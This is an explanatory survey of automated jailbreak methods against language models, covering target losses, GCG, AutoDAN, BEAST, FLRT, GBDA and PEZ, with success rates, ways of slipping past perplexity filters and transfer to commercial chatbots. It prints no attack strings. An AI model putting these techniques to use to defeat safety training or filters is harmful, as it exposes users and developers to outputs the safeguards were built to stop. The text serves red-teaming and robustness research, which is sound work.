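# Energy-based and gradient methods for generating controllable adversarial prompts

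## What is being searched for, and why is the search hard?

An adversarial prompt is an input designed to make a machine-learning model misbehave. For chatbots, researchers are most interested in jailbreaks, which are prompts that produce a kind of reply the developer trained the model to refuse. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, using role-play and invented pretexts. Researchers have since developed algorithms that search for a text that makes the refused reply likely. Some of these algorithms swap one fragment of text for another and keep the swaps that help. Others use gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, to move through a space of numbers that represents text. *COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach. It gives each candidate text an "energy", a score that is low when the text meets every requirement, and then samples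 low-energy texts.

### How a model writes, and how it comes to refuse

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token by an embedding, which is a vector of numbers. It uses the embeddings of the text so far to compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is its unnormalised score for coming next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of each token's probability given all the text before it.

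A model trained only to continue internet text will continue almost anything. Developers therefore train it further, usually with the two techniques described in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023). Instruction tuning trains the model on tasks with written instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs that human raters prefer and discourages those they dislike. After this training, a refusal is by far the most likely reply to a harmful request, but a harmful reply is still possible because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. A jailbreak is a text that raises the probability of the harmful reply enough for the model to produce it.

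The attacker controls only part of the input. A chat application wraps the user's message in markers, often with the developer's instructions in front, and one of these markers always separates the user's last word from the model's first. Carlini and colleagues point out that this makes the attacker's job harder than in earlier work, where the adversarial text came immediately before the output.

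All the gradient methods need access to the model's weights (white-box access) to compute gradients of its outputs. In practice, this limits them to models whose weights anyone can download. Black-box methods only need to send prompts, so they work directly on commercial systems. However, Guo and colleagues observe that black-box methods tend to rely on patterned templates, whereas white-box search produces less predictable attacks without a person having to write them.

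### The search as a list of constraints

Guo and colleagues state the problem in one line. Find a text y such that

cᵢ(y) = 1 for every i = 1, …, m.

Each cᵢ equals 1 if y meets the i-th requirement and 0 otherwise. The first, c₁, is attack success, and c₂ is fluency. The rest are optional and can constrain y's meaning, wording, sentiment or position in the prompt.

Suppose a developer has trained a cooking assistant never to give out a recipe for leek soup. Then c₁ holds if the assistant gives the recipe, and c₂ holds if y reads as ordinary English. A third constraint might require y to mean the same as the original request, and a fourth might require the word "winter". Without c₁, this is controllable text generation, which language-processing researchers had studied for years, and Guo and colleagues built their method on that observation. *TROPT* (2026), which presents an open-source toolbox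 for such searches, defines a more general task of finding a token sequence that optimises some objective when inserted into a model's input. That task includes both this search and recovering the prompt behind a generated image.

The indicators are exact, but they give a search algorithm no measure of progress. Nearly every text scores 0 on c₁, including texts that almost work. Checking c₁ is also slow, because the model has to write its reply and a person or another model has to judge it.

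### The target loss

Researchers therefore replace c₁ with a number that varies smoothly. They choose in advance the opening z of a reply that goes along with the request, and measure how unlikely the model finds it. This is the target loss:

L(y) = −log p(z | prompt containing y).

In the soup example, z might be "Sure, here is a recipe for leek soup". If z had three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, its probability would be 0.04 and the loss about 3.2. A y that raised the middle probability to 0.4 would lower the loss to about 1.8. One pass through the model gives the loss, from which the gradient can be computed.

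*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains why its attack targets only the opening of the reply. A complete reply would be a poor target because a request has many acceptable answers, and the model may favour one that the attacker did not write down. It would also tie the attack to a single request. The intuition was that a model that has begun by agreeing will probably continue to do so. Targeting only the first token would be too weak, since a prompt could make "Sure" likely simply by changing the subject, so the target also repeats the request. GCG, the paper's token-by-token search, minimises this loss, and COLD-Attack uses it as one term of its energy.

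The loss is still an imperfect proxy for success. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's ideal objective as the total probability of every reply that a judge would count as a success. Nobody can compute that sum because there are far too many such replies. The probability of a fixed opening is a different quantity because it includes replies that begin by agreeing and then trail off, change the subject or turn the request into a joke.

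Zhu and colleagues ran 800 GCG attacks on four models and labelled the replies by hand. As the loss fell, outright refusals became rarer, but incomplete and off-target replies took their place, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. They then wrote the target opening into the model's reply, which is equivalent to a loss of zero. Refusals disappeared, but success was still not much higher. A better search algorithm could not have fixed that, so the problem is the objective.

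They also found an opposite fault. A given model may hardly ever use a fixed opening, which makes the loss needlessly hard to lower. When they changed the target's first words to ones that Meta's Llama 3 was more likely to use, the loss fell further and the attacks succeeded more often.

In *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. They judged success by keyword matching. A high target loss generally meant failure, but at low loss, successes and failures overlapped too much to be told apart by their loss.

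A model can therefore appear robust because the attack's objective was weak. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed opening with the expected harmfulness of the model's actual replies, as scored by another language model, and left the search algorithm otherwise unchanged. Against a Llama 3 model protected by circuit breakers, a training method meant to disrupt harmful output as it forms, this raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 2% to 50%. ASR is the share of test requests on which a judge counts the attack as having worked. Much of the defence's apparent strength had come from the weakness of the original objective. *ECHO* (2026) reports a similar result. Its search scored 0.253 on StrongREJECT, a judge that assesses whether a reply is harmful in a usable way, when guided by the likelihood of an affirmative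 opening. This was about a third of the score it reached in the same running time when guided by ratings of the reply itself.

Judges also make errors, so an ASR is hard to interpret without knowing who or what did the judging. When Zhu and colleagues checked attacks on Google's Gemma 2 by hand, they counted about 10% as successes, while existing automatic judges put the figure as high as nearly 40%.

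### Why text is harder than images

There are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible sequences of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. A machine that tested a billion of them every second would need about 10⁸¹ seconds to test them all. Many vocabularies are larger. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, worked with a model that has about 65,000 options at each position, which raises the count for twenty tokens to about 10⁹⁶.

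The search is hard because tokens are discrete, not only because there are so many possible prompts. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels can take more than 10³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ different values, yet attacks on image models are easy. The gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a slight change would lower the loss, so the attacker can make that change and measure again. Replacing a token such as "leek" with another is a jump to a distant embedding, and the gradient predicts the result badly because it describes only the immediate neighbourhood. One way around this is continuous relaxation, which lets a position hold a blend of tokens during the search.

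Carlini and colleagues measured the gap in 2023 by testing attacks on cases they knew could be solved. They first used brute force to find short texts that made GPT-2, a small early model, produce a particular unlikely token. They then ran the best text attacks available at the time over the same space. ARCA, a token-swapping search, solved 11% of the cases, and GBDA, a gradient method, solved 3%. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved 31% and GBDA 10%. On open models that accept images as well as text, the same researchers succeeded every time by adjusting pixels. They concluded that the failure of text attacks was not evidence that the models were robust, and conjectured that better attacks would succeed, which GCG confirmed a month later.

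Images are also easier to constrain. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) explains that a small change to an image's pixels is usually imperceptible and doesn't alter what the image shows, while a changed word is visible and may alter the meaning. Image researchers could therefore cap the size of the change and compare all attacks under the same cap. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), which introduced GBDA, identifies the lack of such a constraint for text as one of two obstacles to adapting image attacks, along with the discreteness of text.

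Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that jailbreak inputs have no natural limit, because a harmful reply is unwelcome whatever the input was. They add that harm has no formal definition to optimise, and describe discrete search as close to random search. Citing evidence from 2024, they also say that human experts still found stronger attacks than any optimiser. Newer algorithms could overturn that comparison, but the argument about definitions does not depend on it.

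### Fluency, stealth and control

Fluency, the second constraint, has a standard measure called perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token of the text, and the perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.83. The model's average uncertainty is the same as for a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and very high for random strings.

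Perplexity comparisons are more reliable within a paper than across papers, because the value depends on the scoring model and the text being scored. For GCG attacks on Vicuna-7B, Guo and colleagues report a perplexity of about 822, using Vicuna-7B itself to score the generated prompts. Xie and colleagues report about 91,000 for GCG attacks on the same model, but they used a separate reference model to score the suffixes, the optimised text appended to each request.

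A prompt is fluent if a language model assigns its wording high probability, and stealthy if it escapes detection, which depends on who or what is checking it. A perplexity filter, which rejects prompts with improbable wording, will pass any fluent prompt, but a human moderator may stop one because its grammatical sentences plainly ask for something forbidden. A defence that cuts off the end of every message removes a fluent suffix as easily as a garbled one, so Guo and colleagues also rewrote the request or hid the attack between two other passages. They warn that fluency does not guarantee stealth, but in their main experiment they credit COLD-Attack with better stealth because of its lower perplexity, which measures only fluency.

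Controllability is the ability to meet whatever constraints the researcher has chosen. These constraints may have nothing to do with stealth. For example, a prompt that has to be cheerful and contain the word "winter" could be conspicuous. Not every attacker needs stealth, either. Carlini and colleagues note that a user jailbreaking a chatbot in their own session has nobody to hide from, while a third party who plants text in someone else's email for an assistant to read may face stricter limits.

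### Why researchers build such attacks

One reason to search for adversarial prompts is to measure how safe a model is. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while harmless replies to ordinary test questions prove very little about the worst case. Public leaderboards now test commercial models with attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. The safeguards of two held, and those of the other two broke for under $300 each. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt, using attacks from public competitions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that tests whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques, with more sophisticated techniques planned for later versions. Gradient search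 is instead suited to models whose weights are open to inspection, where researchers can use it to look for failures that no human tester has thought of.

Attacks are also used to test defences, as in the circuit-breaker result, and to train models. In adversarial training, a developer generates attacks against a model, trains it to refuse them, and repeats the process as the model changes, which requires many attacks. Geisler and colleagues write in their 2024 paper that discrete search typically needs more than 100,000 calls to the model. They consider this too many for adversarial training or large quantitative studies, so they turned to gradient methods.

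## How does search over whole tokens work, and why is its output unreadable?

A token-by-token search works with actual text at every step. It tries different token replacements, measures the target loss for each, and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss. A text of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 640,000 single replacements, and measuring each one exactly takes a pass through the model. Researchers therefore use a faster estimate to draw up a shortlist, and measure only the candidates on it.

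### From universal triggers to GCG

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used such an estimate to find triggers, which are short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen answer whatever text they accompany. If e is the embedding of the current token and e′ that of a candidate, the estimated change in loss is

(e′ − e) · ∇L,

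where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at e. This is the change that would follow if the loss ran in a straight line from e to e′. It costs one dot product per candidate, so a computer can rank the whole vocabulary after a single backward pass, the computation that produces the gradient. Wallace and colleagues then measured the real loss for the best-ranked candidates, moving through the positions from left to right and keeping several partial triggers at each step.

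A nonsensical three-word trigger placed in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Longer triggers worked better but were easier to notice. The researchers banned words with an obvious sentiment to stop the search from returning trivial answers. Such bans are easy to enforce in a token search because the programmer only has to remove the words from the list of candidates.

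*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) uses the technique for a harmless purpose, to find out what models that fill in blanks have already learned about sentiment, facts and whether one sentence follows from another. To test sentiment, the method adds tokens to a review so that the word the model puts in the blank reveals whether the review is favourable. At each step it picks one position, shortlists tokens by their estimated effect, measures the exact effect of each and keeps the best. With the resulting prompt, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. The better prompt added five words with no grammar, and Shin and colleagues remark that a person would be unlikely to think of it. The search therefore produces gibberish even when its aim is harmless.

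GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, represents the token at each position as a one-hot vector, with 1 for the token in use and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The embedding at that position is the sum of all token embeddings weighted by this vector, so the loss has a gradient with respect to every entry, including the zeros. Each component of the gradient estimates how the loss would change if that token's weight increased slightly, and a strongly negative component marks a promising replacement. GCG shortlists the most promising tokens for each position and draws a random batch of replacements from all the shortlists together. It then runs the model on each resulting text to get the exact loss, keeps the text with the lowest loss, and repeats with a new gradient.

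AutoPrompt picks one position and then compares candidate tokens for it, whereas GCG compares candidates from all positions. With the same number of exact measurements per step, GCG made Vicuna-7B produce a prescribed string word for word in 88% of cases, against 25% for AutoPrompt. On Meta's Llama 2, the figures were 57% and 3%. The gap narrowed when any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success, although deciding this sometimes required human judgement. By that measure, GCG reached 99% and AutoPrompt 95% on Vicuna-7B, and 56% and 45% on Llama 2.

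GCG can also add up the losses for many requests and several models to find one suffix that works for all of them. The suffix consists of real tokens, so anyone can paste it into a model that was not used in the search, even one with a different vocabulary. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and tried them on the commercial chatbots of 2023. The share of requests for which at least one suffix worked was 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. As the search went on, success on models outside the search rose and then fell, while the loss kept falling. The researchers read this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the later improvements exploited peculiarities of the models used in the search.

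### Why the gradient only supplies a shortlist

A toy example shows why the exact measurement is necessary. Each token's embedding is a single number x, the loss is (x − 1)², and the vocabulary contains tokens at −1, 0.9 and 3. The current token is at −1, where the loss is 4 and the gradient is −4.

| Move to | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −7.6 | −3.99 |
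| 3 | −16 | 0 |

The gradient ranks the token at 3 first, although moving there from −1 gains nothing because the two points are equally far from the minimum, on opposite sides. The estimate extends the slope at −1 in a straight line, so it predicts a larger gain for a longer jump. A search that used only this estimate would jump to 3 and then back to −1, whereas evaluating both candidates directly would lead it to choose 0.9.

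Embeddings have many dimensions, so the direction of a move matters too. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAO-Attack* that GCG's score combines direction with length. Suppose the loss falls most steeply towards the east. A candidate 3 units east and 4 units north scores 3, while one 2 units due east scores only 2, even though the first moves mostly north. TAO-Attack first keeps the candidates whose direction is closest to steepest descent, then favours longer moves among them.

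TAO-Attack combines this ranking with a loss that also penalises refusals later in the reply. It succeeded on every request tested against Vicuna-7B, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, with a language model checking whether the replies were harmful. GCG succeeded on 98%, 54% and 92% respectively. An earlier refinement called I-GCG also scored 100% on all three, so results on these models no longer distinguish the strongest searches. The new ranking would not help in the toy example either, because both moves point the same way, so TAO-Attack still measures the exact loss before it adopts a candidate.

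The shortlist can be fairly rough. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) replaced GCG's backward pass with a linear formula, fitted beforehand, that predicts the gradient from the model's internal activations. They kept the exact loss measurements. Success rates stayed close to those of ordinary GCG, and where the attacks worked at all, the number of successes per second rose by a factor of 2 to 2.4. The formula must be refitted for each model and type of prompt, which takes extra time. Both this method and ordinary GCG nearly always failed against Qwen3-4B, the newest of the three models tested.

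### Why the result is gibberish

The target loss doesn't depend on whether the suffix is readable. If a polite sentence and a jumble of word fragments make the target reply equally likely, they get the same score.

Unreadable strings also vastly outnumber readable ones. If ordinary prose has a perplexity of 30, or about 30 choices per token, there are roughly 30²⁰, or 3 × 10²⁹, ordinary texts of 20 tokens, out of about 10⁹⁰ possible strings. Fewer than one string in 10⁶⁰ is ordinary, so a search that ignores fluency will almost never end on readable text.

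Replacing tokens one at a time makes readable output even harder to find, because turning one sensible sentence into another usually means changing several words at once, and the half-changed versions in between are often ungrammatical. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, add that a new word early in a sentence can change the meaning of everything after it. Using the larger Vicuna-13B as the scoring model, they measured a perplexity of 287,884 for GCG suffixes made on Vicuna-7B, compared with a median of 126 for ordinary user prompts.

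### Adding fluency to the search

The obvious remedy is to add a penalty for high perplexity to the loss. ARCA, the token-swapping search introduced in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) and tested by Carlini and colleagues the same year, already did this by adding the model's log-probability for the text to the attack objective. According to Zhu and colleagues, ARCA produced readable prompts of up to three tokens, which is too short for a jailbreak.

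*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that adding the penalty to GCG with a small weight left the text odd. As the weight grew, the attack stopped working before the text became consistently ordinary. At the largest weight that still allowed jailbreaks, nearly all the prompts had an acceptable overall perplexity, but only 20% also passed a separate check on each stretch of text.

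Much of this failure comes from the shortlist. In the version Zhu and colleagues tested, GCG used the gradient to shortlist candidates without regard to fluency, and applied the penalty only when it evaluated them. Often none of the candidates fitted the sentence, so even with the penalty, GCG had no good option to select.

Their own method, AutoDAN-Zhu, considers fluency earlier, when shortlisting tokens, and writes the suffix from left to right, as a language model does. (Another group published a different AutoDAN in the same month, so the first author's name distinguishes the two.) For each new position, the method scores every token in the vocabulary by adding the gradient's estimate of how much the token would help the attack to the token's log-probability given the text so far. It shortlists the tokens with the highest totals, computes the exact attack score for each, adds the log-probability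 again and draws one token at random, favoring higher totals. It repeats these steps until the choice settles, then fixes the token and moves to the next position.

A useful side effect of adding the scores is that the attack changes the text mainly where the model gives several tokens similar probabilities. Suppose the attack score favours token B over token A by 1. If the model gives A a probability of 0.10 and B 0.08, their log-probabilities differ by only 0.22, so B wins. After "once upon a", however, the model might give "time" a probability of 0.95 and some rival 0.001. The difference is then about 6.9, so "time" wins even if the attack score favours the rival by 1.

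The table shows how the methods compared when Zhu and colleagues trained one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on others. They scored replies by string matching, which counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. According to their own hand-labelling, this overstated success on Vicuna-7B by about 10%. They set the perplexity filter to reject a tenth of ordinary prompts.

| Model | Method | ASR | ASR behind a perplexity filter | Suffix perplexity |
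|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 96.4% | 0% | 287,884 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG with penalty | 86.9% | 21.1% | 1,143 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN-Zhu | 88.0% | 88.0% | 12 |
| Guanaco-7B | GCG | 96.0% | 0% | 615,979 |
| Guanaco-7B | GCG with penalty | 87.2% | 69.6% | 287 |
| Guanaco-7B | AutoDAN-Zhu | 89.3% | 89.3% | 42 |

The penalty did much better on Guanaco-7B, another open chat model, but that model was also easier to attack. It complied with 28% of the requests without a suffix, compared with 4% for Vicuna-7B.

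AutoDAN-Zhu's suffixes often resembled jailbreaks written by people, with invented settings and fussy formatting instructions, although the objective rewarded neither. They also transferred to other models better than GCG's did. Suffixes made on Vicuna-7B alone succeeded on 58.9% of requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 12.8% for GCG's. To count as a success, an attack also had to get past the provider's filters on prompts and replies. Users can partly control the style. Translating the target reply into French changes the suffix accordingly, and fixing the opening phrase sets the tone for the rest.

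Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, kept the left-to-right order but did not use gradients. Their method, BEAST, keeps several partial suffixes at a time and extends each one with a few tokens sampled from the target model's own predictions. It then measures the target loss of every extended version and keeps the best. According to *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model, BEAST is fast because it needs no backward pass, and one forward pass both scores a candidate and supplies the predictions for its next token.

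With a limit of one minute per prompt, BEAST succeeded on 89% of requests to Vicuna-7B, compared with 46% for the best competing method. AutoDAN-Zhu reached 70% in a run of over an hour per prompt. Sadasivan and colleagues also used string matching, and they sampled five replies to each prompt, which gives an attack several chances to succeed. BEAST has no fluency term, so its text is readable only because the candidates are words the model might have written next. Sampling more candidates gives the attack more choice but also lets in stranger words.

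### When low perplexity is not enough

A stronger search can lower perplexity without making the prompt readable. *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) combined GCG's replacements with BEAST's way of proposing tokens and added a perplexity penalty. The resulting prompts had low perplexity but were still nonsense. Some repeated one token dozens of times, because a language model assigns high probability to a word that has just appeared several times. Others were strings that happened to have high probability under the target model but meant nothing to a person.

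Thompson and Sklar therefore averaged the perplexity over several models, which are unlikely to share the same weaknesses, and added a penalty that rises steeply each time a token is repeated. They acknowledge that this penalty is crude, because it also applies to common words such as "the". They let the search insert and delete tokens as well as replace them, so the prompt's length could vary.

Their other change was to the target loss, whose weaknesses showed up in a new way. The search repeatedly wrote part of the desired opening into the prompt so that the model would repeat it. The loss fell almost to zero, but Llama 2 then went back to refusing partway through its reply. They also measured how unlikely some openings were. For one request, Llama 3 assigned a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to "Here" as its first word and about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ to "Sure".

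They replaced most of the fixed target with a distillation objective. Distillation normally means training one model to imitate another. Here the attacked model's weights stay fixed, and the search looks for a prompt that makes it imitate a copy retrained to comply. In the cooking assistant example, the copy would give out the leek soup recipe when asked. The loss compares the two models' predictions for each token of the copy's reply, or their internal activations at those tokens. This rewards prompts that change the model's behaviour over a longer stretch of the reply, and it uses a reply that the retrained copy would actually give.

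With GPT-4o as the judge, the method succeeded on more than 93% of AdvBench, a set of test requests written by Zou and colleagues, for each of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna-7B, and kept perplexity below 33. Token search can therefore produce prompts that are both fluent and successful. Thompson and Sklar describe the prompts as similar to human writing, which is generous, because the examples they print are grammatical in places but wander from one subject to another. The penalties make each word plausible after the words before it, but none of them requires the whole passage to be coherent. The method also needs more preparation than GCG because it requires training the compliant copy first.

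### Starting from human text

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoided gibberish by starting from a jailbreak written by a person. Its method, AutoDAN-Liu, is a genetic algorithm, a search that combines and alters existing solutions to find better ones. A language model first rewrites the handwritten prompt in many ways. The algorithm scores each version with the same target loss as GCG and keeps the best ones unchanged. It then samples parents from the rest, favoring those with better scores, swaps sentences between them and has the language model reword some of the resulting prompts.

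A second loop scores each word by averaging the scores of the prompts that contain it, and high-scoring words then replace their near-synonyms elsewhere. Liu and colleagues added this loop because the loss stopped changing when they only exchanged sentences.

Every step starts with readable sentences and mostly preserves them, so the prompts can be long and coherent, which is hard to achieve one token at a time. But the search is narrow because Liu and colleagues deliberately keep the candidates close to the original prompt. The results share its subject and structure, so a developer who has trained a model to resist the original may have made it resistant to these variants too. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, AutoDAN-Liu succeeded on all requests to Vicuna-7B but only 26% of those to Llama 2, about half of GCG's rate. The method also can't guarantee that a required phrase will remain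 in the prompt, since the language model may remove it when rewording a sentence.

### Text that has to fit what follows

Most of these methods put the adversarial text at the end of the prompt, though for GCG this is largely a convention. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) also tested GCG with the optimised tokens before the request, and neither position was better on all five models. When they also tried tokens optimised for the front at the end, and counted success in either position, the success rate on Vicuna-7B rose from 83% to 99%, as judged by GPT-4. Part of that gain comes from having two attempts, but testing only one position can make a model look safer than it is.

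Position is a harder problem for fluent text. Suppose the prompt has to end with the fixed sentence "That is why my grandmother made it only in winter." A left-to-right method can write a fluent passage about bicycles in front of it, because each token's fluency score depends only on the words before that token. AutoDAN-Zhu can place its text before the request, and its attack score then depends on the request, but its fluency score does not. To make the passage lead up to the ending, the method would have to judge each token by how well the ending will follow from it. That depends on tokens it has not yet chosen, and by the time it chooses them, the earlier ones are fixed.

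A search that edits a complete draft does not have this limitation, because it can score the whole text at every step. Thompson and Sklar place optimised text on both sides of the request and compute the perplexity of the entire message. But their search still makes small edits, and changing a passage's topic from bicycles to soup would take many edits at once, most of which would make the text worse if made alone. Guo and colleagues treat this problem as a separate task, in which the attack has to fit between two given sentences and read naturally with both.

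## How can gradient descent be applied to text?

Gradient descent needs small changes, which continuous relaxation makes possible by letting each position in the text hold a weighted mixture of tokens. If token j has weight πⱼ and embedding e(j), the model receives the vector

e(π) = Σ πⱼ e(j).

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. When one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the mixture is an ordinary token. Other mixtures don't correspond to any text, but the model can still process them because its layers work on vectors. GCG uses the gradient with respect to these weights only to shortlist replacement tokens, whereas a relaxed search follows the gradient and adjusts all positions at once. Some methods go further and let each position hold any vector.

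Gradient descent can find a mixture of token embeddings with low loss, but the loss can rise when the mixture is converted back into real tokens. This rise is the discretisation gap. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings −1 and +1, and the loss is x². Gradient descent finds the even mixture at 0, where the loss is 0, but each real token has a loss of 1. The mixture is also equally far from both tokens, so it doesn't indicate which one to choose.

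The same thing happens in real models. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, optimised mixtures of tokens freely and then kept only the heaviest token at each position. The loss rose sharply because most of the mixtures were spread over many tokens and lay far from any single one. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a similar failure with a free vector trained to deadlock models that reason in writing before they answer. The vector was often farther from the nearest real tokens than it could move without losing its effect. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), which proposes a rival attack, argues that converting to real tokens also weakens control over other constraints on the text.

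### GBDA: learning a distribution over tokens

GBDA, the method from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, searches for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. It stores a table Θ with one logit for each token at each position. The softmax of each row gives that position's token probabilities, and drawing one token per position produces a text. The goal is to minimise the average loss of these texts. This removes the false solution at 0 in the toy example, because every draw is a real token and an even distribution over the two tokens therefore has an average loss of 1.

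Drawing a token is a jump, however, so no gradient can pass through it. GBDA replaces the draw with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax:

πⱼ = exp((Θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵥ + gᵥ)/T).

Each gⱼ is a fresh random number from the Gumbel distribution. This choice of distribution makes the token with the highest noisy logit an exact draw from the softmax probabilities. The temperature T controls how closely the mixture resembles that one token. For example, if the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the random numbers are 0.1, 1.5 and −0.2, the noisy logits are 2.1, 2.5 and −0.2, so the second token is drawn. At T = 1 the weights are about 0.39, 0.58 and 0.04. At T = 0.1 they are about 0.02, 0.98 and 0, which is nearly a real token. At high temperatures every sample is close to an even mixture, and the false solution returns.

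GBDA's full objective has three terms:

average attack loss + λ₁ × fluency penalty + λ₂ × similarity penalty.

The fluency penalty extends the usual negative log-probability to mixtures of tokens. At each position, it takes the weighted average of −log p over the tokens in the mixture, where p is the probability a language model gives each token after the preceding mixtures. The similarity penalty uses BERTScore, which measures how well one text preserves the meaning of another. For each token of the original, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the new text by comparing vectors that depend on context, then averages these similarities, giving rare words more weight. Both penalties are differentiable, so gradient descent can balance them against the attack objective.

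GBDA originally targeted classifiers, which sort text into categories. On a news dataset, it cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 95.1% to 2.5%, while the best earlier attack had left it at 10.6%. The altered articles had an average similarity of 0.82 to the originals, as measured by a separate sentence encoder on a scale where 1 means identical.

Low temperatures make each sample look like real text, but they do not make the search settle on one text. Geisler and colleagues point out that nothing in Gumbel-softmax encourages the underlying distribution to concentrate on a few tokens. GBDA also draws the token at each position independently. If "leek soup" and "plum cake" both work, the distribution may split its weight evenly between "leek" and "plum" and between "soup" and "cake", so a draw can produce "leek cake". For reasons like this, the GBDA researchers drew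 several texts at the end and stopped at the first one that fooled the classifier.

Chat models were a harder target. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 produce prescribed strings, GBDA failed on both, although GCG often succeeded. *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (2024) applied Gumbel-softmax to the model's reply as well as to the prompt. A safety classifier can then score the softened reply, and the gradient of that score passes back through the reply to the prompt. The search no longer needs a fixed target opening, but it has to relax both texts.

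Researchers also use soft tokens when they don't need to produce text. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses them to calculate how two models respond to small changes in the same input. It leaves out the random noise, and the discretisation gap does not matter for this calculation.

### PEZ: taking the gradient at real tokens

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced a method called PEZ, which computes the loss only on real tokens. PEZ keeps a continuous copy P of the prompt, made of free vectors. At each step it finds the token embedding nearest to each vector, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the copy:

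P ← P − γ ∇L(Proj(P)).

Proj replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding, and γ is the step size.

The copy is useful because it accumulates small movements. If the tokens stay at −1 and +1 but the loss becomes (x − 0.6)², then −1 has a loss of 2.56 and +1 a loss of 0.16. The gradient at −1 is −3.2, so a step size of 0.1 moves the prompt from −1 to −0.68. A method that rounds to the nearest token after every step returns to −1 each time. PEZ leaves the copy at −0.68 and keeps applying the gradient at −1, which moves the copy to −0.36, −0.04 and then 0.28. The nearest token is now +1, which has the lower loss.

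PEZ does not stay there, though. The gradient at +1 is 0.8, which pushes the copy back through 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04 to −0.04, where the nearest token is −1 again. The search then repeats this cycle, holding the better token for four steps out of five. Returning the best prompt found is therefore safer than returning the last one, and Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) did this when they tested PEZ in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*.

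Wen and colleagues borrowed the idea from research on quantised neural networks, whose weights can take only a few values. Researchers in that field had found that rounding the weights after every update gave worse results than keeping a continuous copy.

The researchers tested PEZ mainly on a harmless task, finding a short prompt that would make an image generator produce something similar to a given picture. The loss came from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They then compared the generated pictures with the originals using a larger CLIP model that had played no part in the search. On a collection of web images, eight-token PEZ prompts scored 0.697. A specialised tool scored 0.707, but it used a captioning model, a bank of more than 100,000 phrases and prompts of up to 77 tokens.

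Eight free vectors that were never turned into tokens scored only 0.408, even though the image generator used the same text encoder as the search. Restricting the search to real tokens seems to have helped by ruling out solutions that suited only the search's objective. Lengthening the prompt caused a milder version of this problem, in which the loss kept falling but the pictures were best at about 16 tokens.

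Williams and colleagues compared PEZ, GCG, AutoDAN-Zhu and random search on this task. All four lowered the loss effectively, but prompts from an ordinary image captioner often produced images closer to the original. The CLIP score was a poor proxy for success, much as the target loss is for jailbreaks.

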